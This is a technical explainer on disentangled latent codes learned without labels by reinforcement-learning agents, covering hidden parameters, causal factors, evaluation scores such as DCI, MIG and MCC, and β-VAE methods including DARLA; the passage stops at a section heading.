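# Disentangled latent codes learned without labels in reinforcement-learning agents

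## What is a disentangled code, and when is it learned without labels?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act. It receives observations of its surroundings, chooses actions, and gets a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. If the observations are camera images, a neural network usually condenses the pixels into a short list of numbers, which the rest of the agent works from. This list is called a latent representation, or code. A code is disentangled when different parts of it represent different properties, such as an object's mass, size and position. The agent learned the code without labels if nobody gave it the names or values of these properties during training.

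People want disentangled codes for two reasons. If each part of the code held one quantity, a person could read off what an agent has learned about its surroundings. The agent's behaviour might also transfer to new conditions. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post for researchers, gives the example of a new background colour, which changes many pixels at once and may change the whole code, so that the agent's learned behaviour fails. In a disentangled code, only the part for colour would change. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, already wanted representations that separate the causes behind the data, because these causes tend to change independently and only a few at a time.

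### A robot hand and some blocks

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) simulates a robot hand that handles blocks of different mass, size and shape. The hand has three fingers with three joints each, so an action is a list of nine numbers, for instance the target position of each joint. Observations can be pixels or structured data. In the pixel form, the agent receives six colour images of 128 by 128 pixels at every step, three of the scene and three of the shape it should build, which makes nearly 295,000 numbers. The structured form is a short list of values such as joint positions, block velocities and time left. The reward is the overlap between the blocks and the goal shape, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect fit. An episode is one attempt, lasting at most ten seconds per block, after which the scene resets, perhaps with another block.

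The standard mathematical model of this exchange is the Markov decision process (MDP). Taking action a in state s leads to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a) and brings a reward r. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of γ^t · r_t over all steps t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An encoder is a function f that turns an observation x into a code z = f(x). A common way to train one is to add a decoder g that rebuilds the observation from the code, and to reduce the error ‖x − g(f(x))‖². If the code is much shorter than the observation, the encoder has to keep the information that matters most for rebuilding it. But a code can compress the main factors well and still leave them mixed, as Thomas, Bengio and colleagues (2018) point out in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*.

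### Factors that move and factors that stay fixed

A factor is a quantity in the environment that can vary independently of the others, such as a block's position, mass or colour, or the friction of the floor. State factors, such as the block's position or the angle of a finger joint, change within an episode. Hidden properties, such as mass and friction, stay the same throughout an episode and can be inferred only from their effects.

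*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) gives the standard formal definition of a hidden property. Its example is an agent that swings bats of different weights and lengths. For each bat b, a set of parameters θ_b is drawn and stays fixed until the next bat arrives, and the transition rule becomes T(s′ | s, a, θ_b). The agent never observes θ_b, but θ_b affects the result of every swing. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) still uses this definition.

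Hidden properties are harder to encode because a single image doesn't show them. An image can show where a block is, but not which of two identical-looking blocks is heavier. To infer mass, the encoder needs observations over time, from actions that separate the effect of mass from other effects. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a block that doesn't move when the agent pushes it. The block may be heavy or the floor may be rough, and the agent can't tell which from the push. If the agent grasps and lifts the block, friction with the floor no longer matters, so the outcome depends on the block's mass.

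Whether a property is hidden also depends on what the agent receives. An agent with a camera can see a block's size, but one that gets only the coordinates of the block's centre has to discover the size by handling the block. Some factors fit neither description. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) uses a small grid game called DoorKey as a test. The door in this game keeps its position for the whole episode but is in plain view.

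### Same information, different arrangement

Suppose two blocks have the same size but different masses, with size and mass each measured on a scale from 0 to 10. Here are two codes for them.

| | Mass | Size | Code (mass, size) | Code (mass + size, mass − size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Block B | 5 | 1 | (5, 1) | (6, 4) |

The mixed code in the last column keeps all the information, since half the sum of its two numbers is the mass and half their difference is the size. But blocks A and B differ only in mass, and that difference changes one number in the code (mass, size) and both numbers in the mixed code. Changing one number in the mixed code also changes both factors. For example, if the first number of block A's mixed code rises from 4 to 6 and the second stays at 2, the code describes a block of mass 4 and size 2.

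Training often gives no reason to prefer one arrangement over the other. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove this for LeJEPA, a label-free method. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar codes to two views of the same scene, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the codes as a whole spread out in a round Gaussian cloud. If the true factors z are independent Gaussians that drift in a simple way between views, the best possible code is Qz, where Q can be any rotation or reflection. With mass and size rescaled to the same spread, the mixed code above, divided by √2, is one such Qz, so it scores exactly as well as (mass, size).

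The rotation may not matter for an agent that only has to act. Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the rotated code yields the same actions at the same cost, provided that rotation doesn't change the cost function. So a code can work well for control even if no single part of it represents a block's mass.

There is no agreed definition of "disentangled", as Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, note in their survey of earlier work. Three requirements recur in it:

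- Each part of the code holds at most one factor.
- Each factor sits in only one part.
- The code as a whole keeps all the information about the factors.

The mixed code meets the last requirement and fails the other two. A code can also meet one of the first two requirements without the other. In the code (mass, mass², size), every part holds a single factor, but mass takes up two parts. If mass and size are instead combined into one number, each factor is in only one part, but that part holds both factors. In the strict sense, a code is disentangled when each factor has exactly one part, which holds no other factor.

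The order and scale of a code's parts do not affect whether it is disentangled. A code (−2 × size, mass) is as disentangled as (mass, size), since an agent could not learn from any data which factor should come first or what units to use. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe two models that keep a red and a blue block in opposite slots and make identical predictions. Factors are therefore identifiable when the data and the assumptions determine them up to reordering and rescaling. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues are slightly less strict and allow any invertible function of each factor, such as the logarithm of the mass. The standard is often much weaker in work on hidden properties. Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, treat their code as an embedding of the true parameters, and the embedding need not have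 the same number of dimensions as the parameters.

All these definitions have difficulty with correlated factors. If every block is made of the same wood, larger blocks are heavier, so the part of the code that represents size lets you guess the mass, however good the encoder is. Almudévar and Ortega therefore propose a weaker condition, that the part for size should carry no further information about mass once the true size is known. In symbols, I(Z_j ; other factors | Y_i) = 0, where Z_j is the part, Y_i is its factor and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Agents constantly face this problem because their own behaviour makes factors correlated. For example, a block moves with the hand that grips it.

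### Causal factors and interventions

To intervene on a variable is to set it to a chosen value and leave the rest alone. This is written do(variable = value). In the simulator of Ahmed and colleagues, a user can intervene directly on block size, as in do(block_size = 0.065), or on mass, friction, colour or gravity.

A causal factor is a factor which, if set to another value with all else equal, changes what the agent observes under some sequence of actions. Sontakke and colleagues write the condition for a factor h, two different values v and v′, a sequence of actions a and the resulting observations o as

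p(o | do(h = v), a) ≠ p(o | do(h = v′), a).

Their full definition also requires the outcomes to fall into clearly separate groups. Causal curiosity, their reward, builds on this requirement by favouring action sequences that produce two such groups. Because the definition requires only that some sequence of actions reveal a factor, mass qualifies even though it makes no difference while the hand rests, since it makes a large difference when the hand lifts. Whether a factor qualifies also depends on what the agent observes. Colour is a causal factor for an agent with a camera, but not for one that receives only coordinates, because no sequence of actions will reveal it.

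Setting a variable to a value differs from observing that it has that value. Among blocks of the same wood, large ones are hard to lift because they are heavy. But do(size = large), with the mass unchanged, produces a large, light block that may be easy to lift. Kori and Russo draw the same distinction for actions. What tends to follow an action in recorded data matches the effect of do(action) if the actions were random, or if no unmeasured cause influenced both the action and its outcome. Otherwise, the data can help predict what will follow an action but can't establish the action's effect.

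In the literature, "intervention" can mean an action the agent takes, such as moving a block, or a change that only the person running the simulator can make, such as setting the block's mass. Resani and Shi (2026), for example, intervene on actions in *Do-JEPA*. They run a simulator twice from the same saved state with the same random noise, once with the action of interest and once with a reference action, which does nothing in most of their settings. They then train a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, to predict the difference between the two futures.

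### Help that is not a label

Labels here are the names or values of the factors. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) distinguishes unsupervised methods from semi-supervised ones, which receive true factor values for some of the data. Researchers may still use labels after training to test what a code holds. Training without labels can still require other information or tools. Resani and Shi state that their objective needs no object identities and no graph of which object affects which. They also state that parts of it have other requirements, including a simulator that can restore an exact state and, for some training terms, a code already divided into one slot per object.

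Some such help is unavoidable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that label-free disentangling is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the method and the data. A label-free method may therefore receive any of the following:

- A reward for a task. A reward for filling a goal shape makes the block's position matter and its colour irrelevant, so it already points to some factors. Ahmed and colleagues had no success with the plain overlap reward and gave their agents a more detailed one, designed by hand.
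- The number of factors. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues set the length of the code separately for each environment, from two numbers for a plain grid to seven for DoorKey. Perez and colleagues, in one version of their model, reserve a separate part for each aspect of the task that they know to vary. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris do without this help and infer the number from data.
- Exact measurements instead of pixels. The agents of Sontakke and colleagues receive the position and orientation of the block while they look for informative actions.
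- A training set in which only chosen factors vary. The same agents meet 5 blocks that differ in mass, or 30 that differ in mass and size, or 60 that differ in mass, size and shape. Gravity and friction could vary in the simulator, but the researchers held them fixed.
- Notice of when a hidden property changes. The agent of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris knows when it has picked up a new bat, and so which swings belong together.
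- Control over the simulator. Besides the saved states of Resani and Shi, this includes the freedom to reset every environment and try the same actions in each, which Sontakke and colleagues rely on.
- An action that does nothing. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compare the effect of every other action with it.
- Matched examples. A method may receive pairs of images that share certain factors, or the same physical scene against two backgrounds.
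- Labels for choosing among finished models. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They could not pick out the good models without true labels.

Some of these kinds of help matter much more than others. An agent that receives exact positions already has its state factors separated and only has to find the hidden properties. If only mass varies across the training blocks, any code that sorts the blocks by how they behave will track mass, regardless of the method. Knowing the number of factors helps much less, because a code of the right length can still store the sum and difference of two factors instead of each factor separately.

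## What tests show that a code tracks separate causal factors?

Researchers usually test a code in a simulator, where they know the true value of every factor and can record it with the encoder's output. The simpler tests measure how well the code predicts a factor. Harder tests change a factor, or part of the code, and measure the effect. A code can pass the simpler tests and fail the harder ones, so readers need to know which test produced a published score to interpret it.

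### Is the factor in the code at all?

A probe is a small model trained afterwards to predict a known factor from a code. In the weakest test, the probe receives the whole code and predicts, for instance, the mass of blocks it has not met before. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the factor).

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average mass every time scores 0.

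A high score shows that the code contains the factor in a form this probe can extract, but not how the code arranges its contents. Probes can score just as high on raw images. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) trained probes on photographs of a robot arm holding objects, with seven known factors such as the object's colour and the arm's rotation. Neural-network probes scored 0.99 out of a perfect 1 on both the raw pixels and the ten-number code of a trained autoencoder. A fair comparison for any code is therefore a probe trained on the encoder's input. For a hidden property such as mass, that input is a sequence of observations.

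The result also depends on the size of the probe. A linear probe can recover a factor only if the factor is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code, but a large network can also recover factors encoded in more complicated ways. Eastwood and colleagues therefore train probes of increasing size and plot error against size. They use the area under this curve to compute a score called explicitness, which is 1 if the smallest probe does as well as any larger one.

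### The R² matrix

To find out whether each factor has its own part, the tester has to look at the parts one at a time. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Collect a test set of true states and the codes that go with them.
2. For every part i and every factor j, train a separate small network to predict factor j from part i alone. Seven parts and seven factors take 49 networks.
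3. Write the R² of each network into a matrix, with one row per part and one column per factor.
4. Reorder the parts so that the diagonal has the largest possible sum. This step is necessary because the order of the parts is arbitrary. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one matching, finds the best order without trying them all.
5. Report the mean of the diagonal and the mean, over all rows, of the largest value off the diagonal.

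If each part of a code holds one factor and the factors are independent, the diagonal mean is 1 and the off-diagonal mean is 0. Both means are needed to distinguish a code that loses a factor from one that mixes factors. Suppose a code should hold mass and size, but its first number is the mass and its second is noise. The diagonal mean is 0.5 because the code has lost the size, and the off-diagonal mean is 0. A code that keeps both factors but mixes them can have the same diagonal mean and a much higher off-diagonal mean.

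In some environments, no code can reach 1 and 0. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues give the example of Taxi, a grid game in which a passenger moves only when riding in the taxi. The taxi's position therefore helps predict the passenger's, even in a perfect code. On DoorKey, their method averaged 0.57 and 0.25.

### A code rotated by 45 degrees

The difference between the whole-code probe and the R² matrix is easiest to see in a small example. Let m be a block's mass and s its size, independent of each other and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An encoder produces the code

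c₁ = (m − s)/√2, c₂ = (m + s)/√2.

This is the mixed sum-and-difference code from the earlier two-block example, apart from order and scale. It rotates every point by 45 degrees on a graph with mass on one axis and size on the other.

A linear probe on the whole code recovers both factors exactly, since m = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and s = (c₂ − c₁)/√2. A linear probe on c₁ alone predicts m with an R² of 0.5. Both c₁ and m have variance 1, so their correlation is the average of c₁ · m = (m² − ms)/√2. The average of m² is 1 and that of ms is 0, so the correlation is 1/√2, and R² is its square. The other three pairs of a code part and a factor also give an R² of 0.5.

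| Input to the probe | R² for mass | R² for size |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c₂ alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole code | 1 | 1 |

Reordering the parts doesn't help, because all four entries are equal. Nonlinear networks don't help either, because a linear probe already gives the best guess. If c₂ is known, mass and size are interchangeable, so the best guess for each is half their sum.

### Mutual information and the DCI scores

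R² measures how well a part predicts the value of a factor. Mutual information measures any kind of dependence between a part Z and a factor V:

I(Z; V) = Σ p(z, v) · log [ p(z, v) / (p(z) p(v)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is 0 if Z and V are independent. If V has finitely many values, the maximum is the entropy H(V), the uncertainty about V before anyone looks at the code. In the rotated code, each part carries half a bit about each factor.

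Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, built a score on this quantity, the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor V_k, they find the part that carries the most information about it and the part that carries the second most. They then average the difference over all K factors:

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [ I(Z_first; V_k) − I(Z_second; V_k) ] / H(V_k).

The rotated code scores 0 because its two parts are equally informative about each factor. The code (mass, mass², size) scores 0.5 because its first two parts are equally informative about mass. But the MIG can fail to detect a part that holds two factors. If one part stores a mass of 3 and a size of 1 as the digits 31, and the other part is noise, the code still gets a perfect score of 1.

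To avoid such gaps, Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, score codes on disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They train one regressor per factor on the whole code and record R_ij, the importance of part i of the code for predicting factor j. In a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, R_ij is the absolute value of the part's weight. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of splits that use the part.

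For disentanglement, they turn the importances of part i into shares P_ij that sum to 1 over the factors, and compute

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij · log_K P_ij.

A part that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a part that matters equally for all K factors scores 0. With two factors, a part whose importance is 90% for mass and 10% for size scores only 0.53. The overall score, D, is the average of these scores, weighted by each part's importance. Completeness, C, applies the same formula to each factor's shares over the parts, so it falls when several parts hold the same factor. Informativeness, I, is the result of the whole-code probe. The three scores match the three requirements for a disentangled code. With linear regressors, the rotated code has perfect informativeness, but D and C are both 0.

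Eastwood and colleagues later proved that if D, C and I are all 1, the regressors are linear and the code has as many parts as there are factors, then the code equals the standardised factors up to order and sign. When scores are below 1, the choice of regressor can reverse which representation scores higher. On the robot-arm photographs, raw pixels had a disentanglement of 0.22 with neural-network regressors and 0.84 with random forests. A β-VAE, an autoencoder trained with extra pressure towards independent parts, scored 0.46 and 0.39.

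Low scores can mislead too. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, point out that an angle stored as one number jumps at the end of a full turn, while its sine and cosine vary smoothly. Storing the sine and cosine is sensible, but using two parts of the code for one factor lowers completeness. Eastwood and Williams note that if the observations depend linearly on factors with a spherically symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians of equal spread, the data don't determine the right rotation, so D and C depend on an arbitrary choice. A low score for LeJEPA under the conditions that Klindt and colleagues analysed would be an example.

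### Changing one factor in the environment

Prediction tests can't distinguish a part of the code that tracks size from one that tracks mass if the two always vary together, as in blocks of the same wood. A stronger test is to change only the mass and check which parts of the code change, which ideally is just one. To test a hidden property like mass, the tester has to repeat the same actions from the same starting state, because a different push would also change the code. If no part changes, the actions may not have revealed the mass, so the tester should try other actions.

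An early test, which Carbonneau and colleagues call Z-diff, holds one factor fixed across pairs of images and trains a linear classifier to identify that factor from the differences between the images' codes. Chen and colleagues object that this doesn't check whether each factor is represented in a single part of the code.

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, measure how far the wrong factors can move a part. Their interventional robustness score, for a part that is supposed to hold mass, works like this:

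1. Set the mass to some value and average the part over all settings of the other factors.
2. Set the other factors to particular values, keep the mass, and measure how far the part moves from that average.
3. Record the largest such shift, and average these largest shifts over all masses, weighted by how often each mass occurs.
4. Divide by the largest shift that occurs when every factor may change, and subtract the result from 1.

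A score of 1 means that only mass moves the part. Because the score uses the worst case, it detects faults that averages miss. Suter and colleagues trained five models on images of simple shapes and compared all 50 parts of the models' codes. One part varied almost linearly with the shape's scale. It ranked in the top 18% by the importance measure of Eastwood and Williams and in the top third by mutual information, but in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changes in position or orientation could also shift it considerably.

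Robustness alone doesn't show that a code is useful. In this comparison, the model with the highest robustness (0.72) also had the lowest informativeness. Reports of robustness should therefore include results from a probe of the whole code.

Suter and colleagues can also estimate the score from labelled recordings, without a simulator. Their example is a 3D printer that can print some shapes only in certain colours, so shape and colour are correlated in the data. Averaging over the other factors in the right proportions corrects for this, provided that the factors don't cause one another and the relevant combinations occur in the data. State factors often do cause one another. When a hand grips a block, for example, the hand's position causes the block's position, so the tester needs a simulator that can set the two separately.

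When factors cause one another, researchers may also compare the causal graph among the parts of the code with the true graph. The structural Hamming distance counts the arrows that differ. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that entangled codes can reach a perfect distance of 0, so researchers still need to check whether each part tracks a single factor.

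### Changing one part of the code

An encoder may keep mass in a clean, separate part that the rest of the agent ignores. To test whether the agent uses the part as mass, the tester intervenes on the code. For a world model, the procedure could be:

1. Let the agent handle a light block and a heavy block that are otherwise identical, and store both codes.
2. Copy the supposed mass part from the heavy block's code into the light block's code.
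3. Have the world model predict what happens when the hand pushes the block, using the edited code.
4. In the simulator, set the light block's mass to the heavy value and carry out the same push.
5. Compare the prediction with the real outcome, and repeat the comparison with the unedited code and with edits to other parts.

If only the edit to the mass part brings the prediction close to the real outcome, the model uses that part as the mass. For an agent without a world model, the tester compares actions instead, such as how firmly the hand grips. The rotated code fails the test even though it contains all the information, because copying one of its two numbers changes the apparent size along with the mass.

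A latent traversal, a row of images made by changing one part of the code, is a looser version of the same test. Suter and colleagues note that researchers rely on it when they don't know the true factors. A person then judges the images by eye and has no real intervention to compare them to.

An edit can also fail even when the code separates the factors. If all the training blocks were made of the same wood, editing the code to represent a large, light block produces a code unlike any in training, and the network may predict poorly from it. Testers should therefore use combinations that occurred in training where possible. They should also try the edit from many starting states, since a part of the code may represent mass in some situations and not in others.

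### Binary codes

An agent trained with causal curiosity performs an experiment on many blocks and sorts the outcomes into two clusters. Each experiment adds one binary digit to a block's code, indicating which cluster the block's outcome belongs to. Two common scores for these digits measure different things.

The silhouette score measures how tight and well separated the clusters are. For each outcome, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b) over all outcomes. It can be computed without labels.

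The F1 score compares the clusters with the true groups. If one cluster is taken to mean "heavy", precision is the share of its blocks that really are heavy, and recall is the share of all heavy blocks that it contains. Then

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Clusters can be tight and well separated but group objects by a factor other than the one being tested. Suppose there are ten light and ten heavy blocks, and half of each group is large. A push moves every small block about 10 cm and every large block about 2 cm, whatever its mass, and outcomes within a cluster differ by about 0.5 cm. The silhouette score is (8 − 0.5)/8, or about 0.94. But the agent's digit encodes size, so each cluster contains five heavy and five light blocks, and the F1 score for mass is 0.5, no better than guessing.

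Arana-Catania and Guo (2025) report a real case of this kind in *Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity*. The agent was supposed to sort blocks by their friction against spinning while the size of the blocks varied. The silhouette score was 0.77, but the F1 score was only 0.55. They included the F1 score in the agent's reward, so their agents trained with labels, unlike those of Sontakke and colleagues, whose reward used only the clusters.

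When a code has several digits, the tester can compute F1 for each digit against each factor, as in the R² matrix. The test set must contain all combinations of the factors, or a digit that tracks size will also score well on mass.

### Why better transfer is weak evidence

Papers on disentangled codes often report that an agent with such a code learns faster or copes better with new conditions. These gains are a good reason to use the code, but they may have nothing to do with whether it separates causal factors. The code may help because it includes information about mass that the comparison code lost, omits the background, is shorter, or suits a small network better.

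Eastwood and colleagues tested which properties of a code go with good performance. They trained 30 autoencoders and used small probes on 14 tasks, half of them weighted sums of the factors and half yes-or-no questions about one factor. With linear probes, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with performance. Disentanglement and completeness had much weaker correlations, as Träuble and colleagues had found in 2022 for reinforcement-learning tasks. Tasks built from weighted sums favour mixed codes, since a linear probe can absorb the mixing, so these results don't show that separation is useless, only that performance can vary for other reasons.

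The right control is an equally informative but entangled code. Researchers can make one by multiplying the disentangled code by a fixed random rotation, then train the same kind of agent on it from scratch. The rotation changes only how the information is arranged, not the information itself or the code's length. If the agent with the rotated code transfers equally well, separation did not cause the improvement in transfer.

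That is the likely result in many settings. A network whose first layer forms weighted sums of all its inputs can learn to undo the rotation, and Klindt and colleagues proved that rotation need not affect planning. Separation is more likely to matter when the learner has to select a few parts of the code. Suter and colleagues describe a robot that needs an object's shape and position to grasp it but should ignore its colour. If colour has its own part of the code, the robot can ignore that part. In a rotated code, every part depends partly on colour, so the robot has to work out how to cancel its effect.

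A rougher control is to compare two trained models with similar informativeness. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports such a pair. On images of simple shapes, a β-VAE had the best disentanglement of the models compared, but a standard autoencoder of the same family was nearly as informative. The extra pressure in the β-VAE seems mainly to have rearranged the information. Unlike a rotation, this comparison doesn't rule out other differences between the models.

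### Other controls

Several further controls apply to all of these tests:

- An untrained encoder. A network with random weights still passes on much of the image, so a probe on its code can score well. Only the difference from this baseline is due to training.
- A code of pure noise. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches parts to factors one to one and averages the correlations of the matched pairs. With half as many parts as test samples, random numbers scored 0.83. The correlation of noise with a factor is typically about 1/√n for n samples, but the matching picks the best of m parts, which raises it to about √(2 log m / n). Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once m exceeds a tenth of n.
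- Several random seeds. One good run proves little, given how much the results of Locatello and colleagues varied with the seed. The tester must match the parts to the factors in each run before averaging, because mass may be in the first part in one run and the fourth in another.
- Factors that are correlated in training and uncorrelated in testing. If large blocks were usually heavy in training, the encoder may have stored size in place of mass. Testing on blocks with the same correlation would hide this.

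The last control matters because correlation can make a mixed code look almost perfect. The table compares the separate code (m, s) with the mildly mixed code (m + s/2, s + m/2), again for normally distributed factors with variance 1. It gives the mean diagonal of the R² matrix and the mean largest off-diagonal value.

| Code | Independent factors | Factors with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (m, s) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.81 |
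| (m + s/2, s + m/2) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.98 and 0.91 |

The mixing is obvious when the factors are independent. When their correlation is 0.9, the diagonals differ by only 0.02, and even the perfect code has a high off-diagonal value. Joshi and colleagues proved that MCC similarly approaches 1 for mixed codes as the correlation between factors approaches 1.

Decorrelating the test set is easier when every combination of factors exists. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the most common combinations in training were only four times as likely as the rarest, so the encoder was still trained on all of them. If some combinations never occur in training, a poor result on them may mean that the encoder mixed the factors, or only that the images were unfamiliar.

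### How well the scores agree

Different scores often rank different models highest. Carbonneau and colleagues describe a large comparison in which five of six scores agreed on simple images of shapes but only mildly on more realistic images. Even scores that correlate well overall can rank different models first. In Suter and colleagues' comparison of five models, the one ranked first for robustness came last on Eastwood and Williams's importance measure. In 2025, *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* also found notable disagreements among five evaluation methods.

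Some of this is expected, since the scores measure different properties. Joshi and colleagues show that some scores are also simply wrong. They built codes from the true factors by formula, without training an encoder, so they knew the correct score. No score they tested met all four of their requirements: to be unaffected by correlations among factors, to detect when a code loses independent information, to stay the same when a code has extra parts, and to be near 0 for noise.

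The whole-code linear R² was the most reliable score under correlation and noise, but rotating the code doesn't change it, so it can't show whether the code separates the factors. The scores that do test this failed in several ways. MCC gave a perfect score to a code that had kept only one factor, because it counts only matched pairs. It also fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of code parts per factor rose from 2 to 10, although the code still determined every factor. DCI disentanglement dropped to nearly 0 for moderately mixed codes, which makes them hard to tell from useless ones. It was too high for mixed codes with many spare parts, rising from 0.42 with 1.5 parts per factor to 0.80 with 10.

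Scores are also harder to interpret when some factors determine others. A block's mass is its density times its volume, so a code that contains density and volume loses no information by leaving out mass. Joshi and colleagues found that no current score accounts for this when a factor depends on two or more others, as mass does. In such cases, a code's score depends on which quantities the tester listed as factors.

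Joshi and colleagues used constructed codes, so their results don't show how often these errors occur with trained encoders. But the conditions that produce the errors are common. World models often have far more parts than there are factors, and an agent's own behaviour makes factors correlated. They recommend reporting the score of a noise code alongside every result, and using several scores when a code has spare parts. They also reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors. MCC was the main score in 25 of them, R² in 9 and DCI in 2, while several others used no standard score and relied on the training objective or visual inspection.

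## Can an agent find the factors by watching alone?

The earliest label-free methods for agents trained the encoder on images alone, without using rewards or the agent's actions. Researchers hoped that a suitable training objective would be enough to separate the factors. Most of these objectives came from the variational autoencoder.

### The variational autoencoder and the β-VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder with a noisy code. For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for every part i of the code. The network then draws each part from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the result. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as the code.

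Training a β-VAE means maximising

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, given the noisy code z. It is high when the reconstruction is accurate. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z), the prior, is a fixed distribution in which all parts are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. For normal distributions it equals

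½ Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − ln σ_i² − 1).

A part that has mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds nothing to this sum, but it also gives the decoder no information. To be informative, a part needs means that differ between images and noise small enough to tell those means apart, and both increase the sum. The second term therefore penalizes information, and β sets how strongly. With β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE.

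Researchers had two reasons to expect that a β above 1 would separate factors. First, the prior has independent parts, so pressure to match it should make the code's parts independent too. Second, the penalty on information can favour storing factors separately. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, analysed this as a trade-off between information and reconstruction error. For example, suppose a block's position and brightness vary independently, each with variance 1. A good reconstruction needs an error variance of at most 0.01 for position, since a small shift changes many pixels, but at most 0.25 for brightness. Storing a quantity with error variance v takes at least ½ ln(1/v) nats of information.

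- With one factor in each part, the cost is ½ ln 100 + ½ ln 4, or about 3.0.
- In a code rotated by 45 degrees, the noise in each part affects position and brightness equally. Both parts then need an error variance of 0.01, and the cost is ln 100, or about 4.6.

The rotated code wastes information on the brightness, and a larger β penalises this waste more heavily. But if the images required equal precision for both factors, the two codes would incur the same penalty.

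A large β also makes the code lose detail. According to *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024), finding the β that best balances separation against reconstruction is practically intractable. Burgess and colleagues proposed starting with a very low limit on how much information the code can carry and raising it during training, so that the encoder can add factors one at a time, beginning with the one that most improves reconstruction.

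### DARLA

Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, gave the β-VAE its first large test in reinforcement learning. They wanted agents that keep working when familiar things appear in new combinations. If oranges always appear in blue rooms and apples in red ones, an agent rewarded for oranges may learn a code for "orange in a blue room", which fails when the rooms are swapped. DARLA tries to avoid this in three stages:

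1. Learning to see. An agent with a simple fixed behaviour collects images, and a β-VAE trains on them. There is no task and no reward.
2. Learning to act. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on its codes in a source environment.
3. Transfer. They test the agent in a changed environment without further training.

One environment was DeepMind Lab, a 3D game in which the agent walks through a pink or a green room and collects objects. Cans and balloons earned +1, and hats and cakes −1. In the first stage, the encoder received images of every object in both rooms. In the second stage, the agent met hats and cans only in the green room, and the transfer test then put them in the pink room. The other environment was a robot arm that had to reach for an object. After training in simulation, the arm was tested with new camera angles and object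 colours, or in the real world.

In DeepMind Lab, a β high enough to separate the room from the objects also made the objects disappear from the reconstructions. The researchers therefore trained the β-VAE to reconstruct another autoencoder's internal features instead of the pixels.

Across the transfer tests, DARLA's median improvement was 270.3%. Higgins and colleagues also ran the same three stages with a β-VAE that had a lower β and a mixed code, and with an ordinary denoising autoencoder. Both versions trained on the same images as DARLA but transferred significantly worse. When they varied β in DeepMind Lab, how well the code separated the factors correlated with transfer performance at 0.6.

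But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of separation, because β changes both how much information a code holds and how that information is arranged. DARLA's encoder used only 8 of its 32 parts for the robot arm and 20 for DeepMind Lab, while the mixed β-VAE used all 32. The shorter code may have helped by leaving out details that differed between the environments. A randomly rotated copy of DARLA's code would have been a cleaner control.

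The result also depended on the images used in the first stage. Higgins and colleagues deliberately showed every object in both rooms, and for the robot arm they placed phantom objects at random so that the arm's position would not predict the object's. An agent that trains its encoder on whatever it happens to see would not have this advantage.

### Why images alone can't settle the matter

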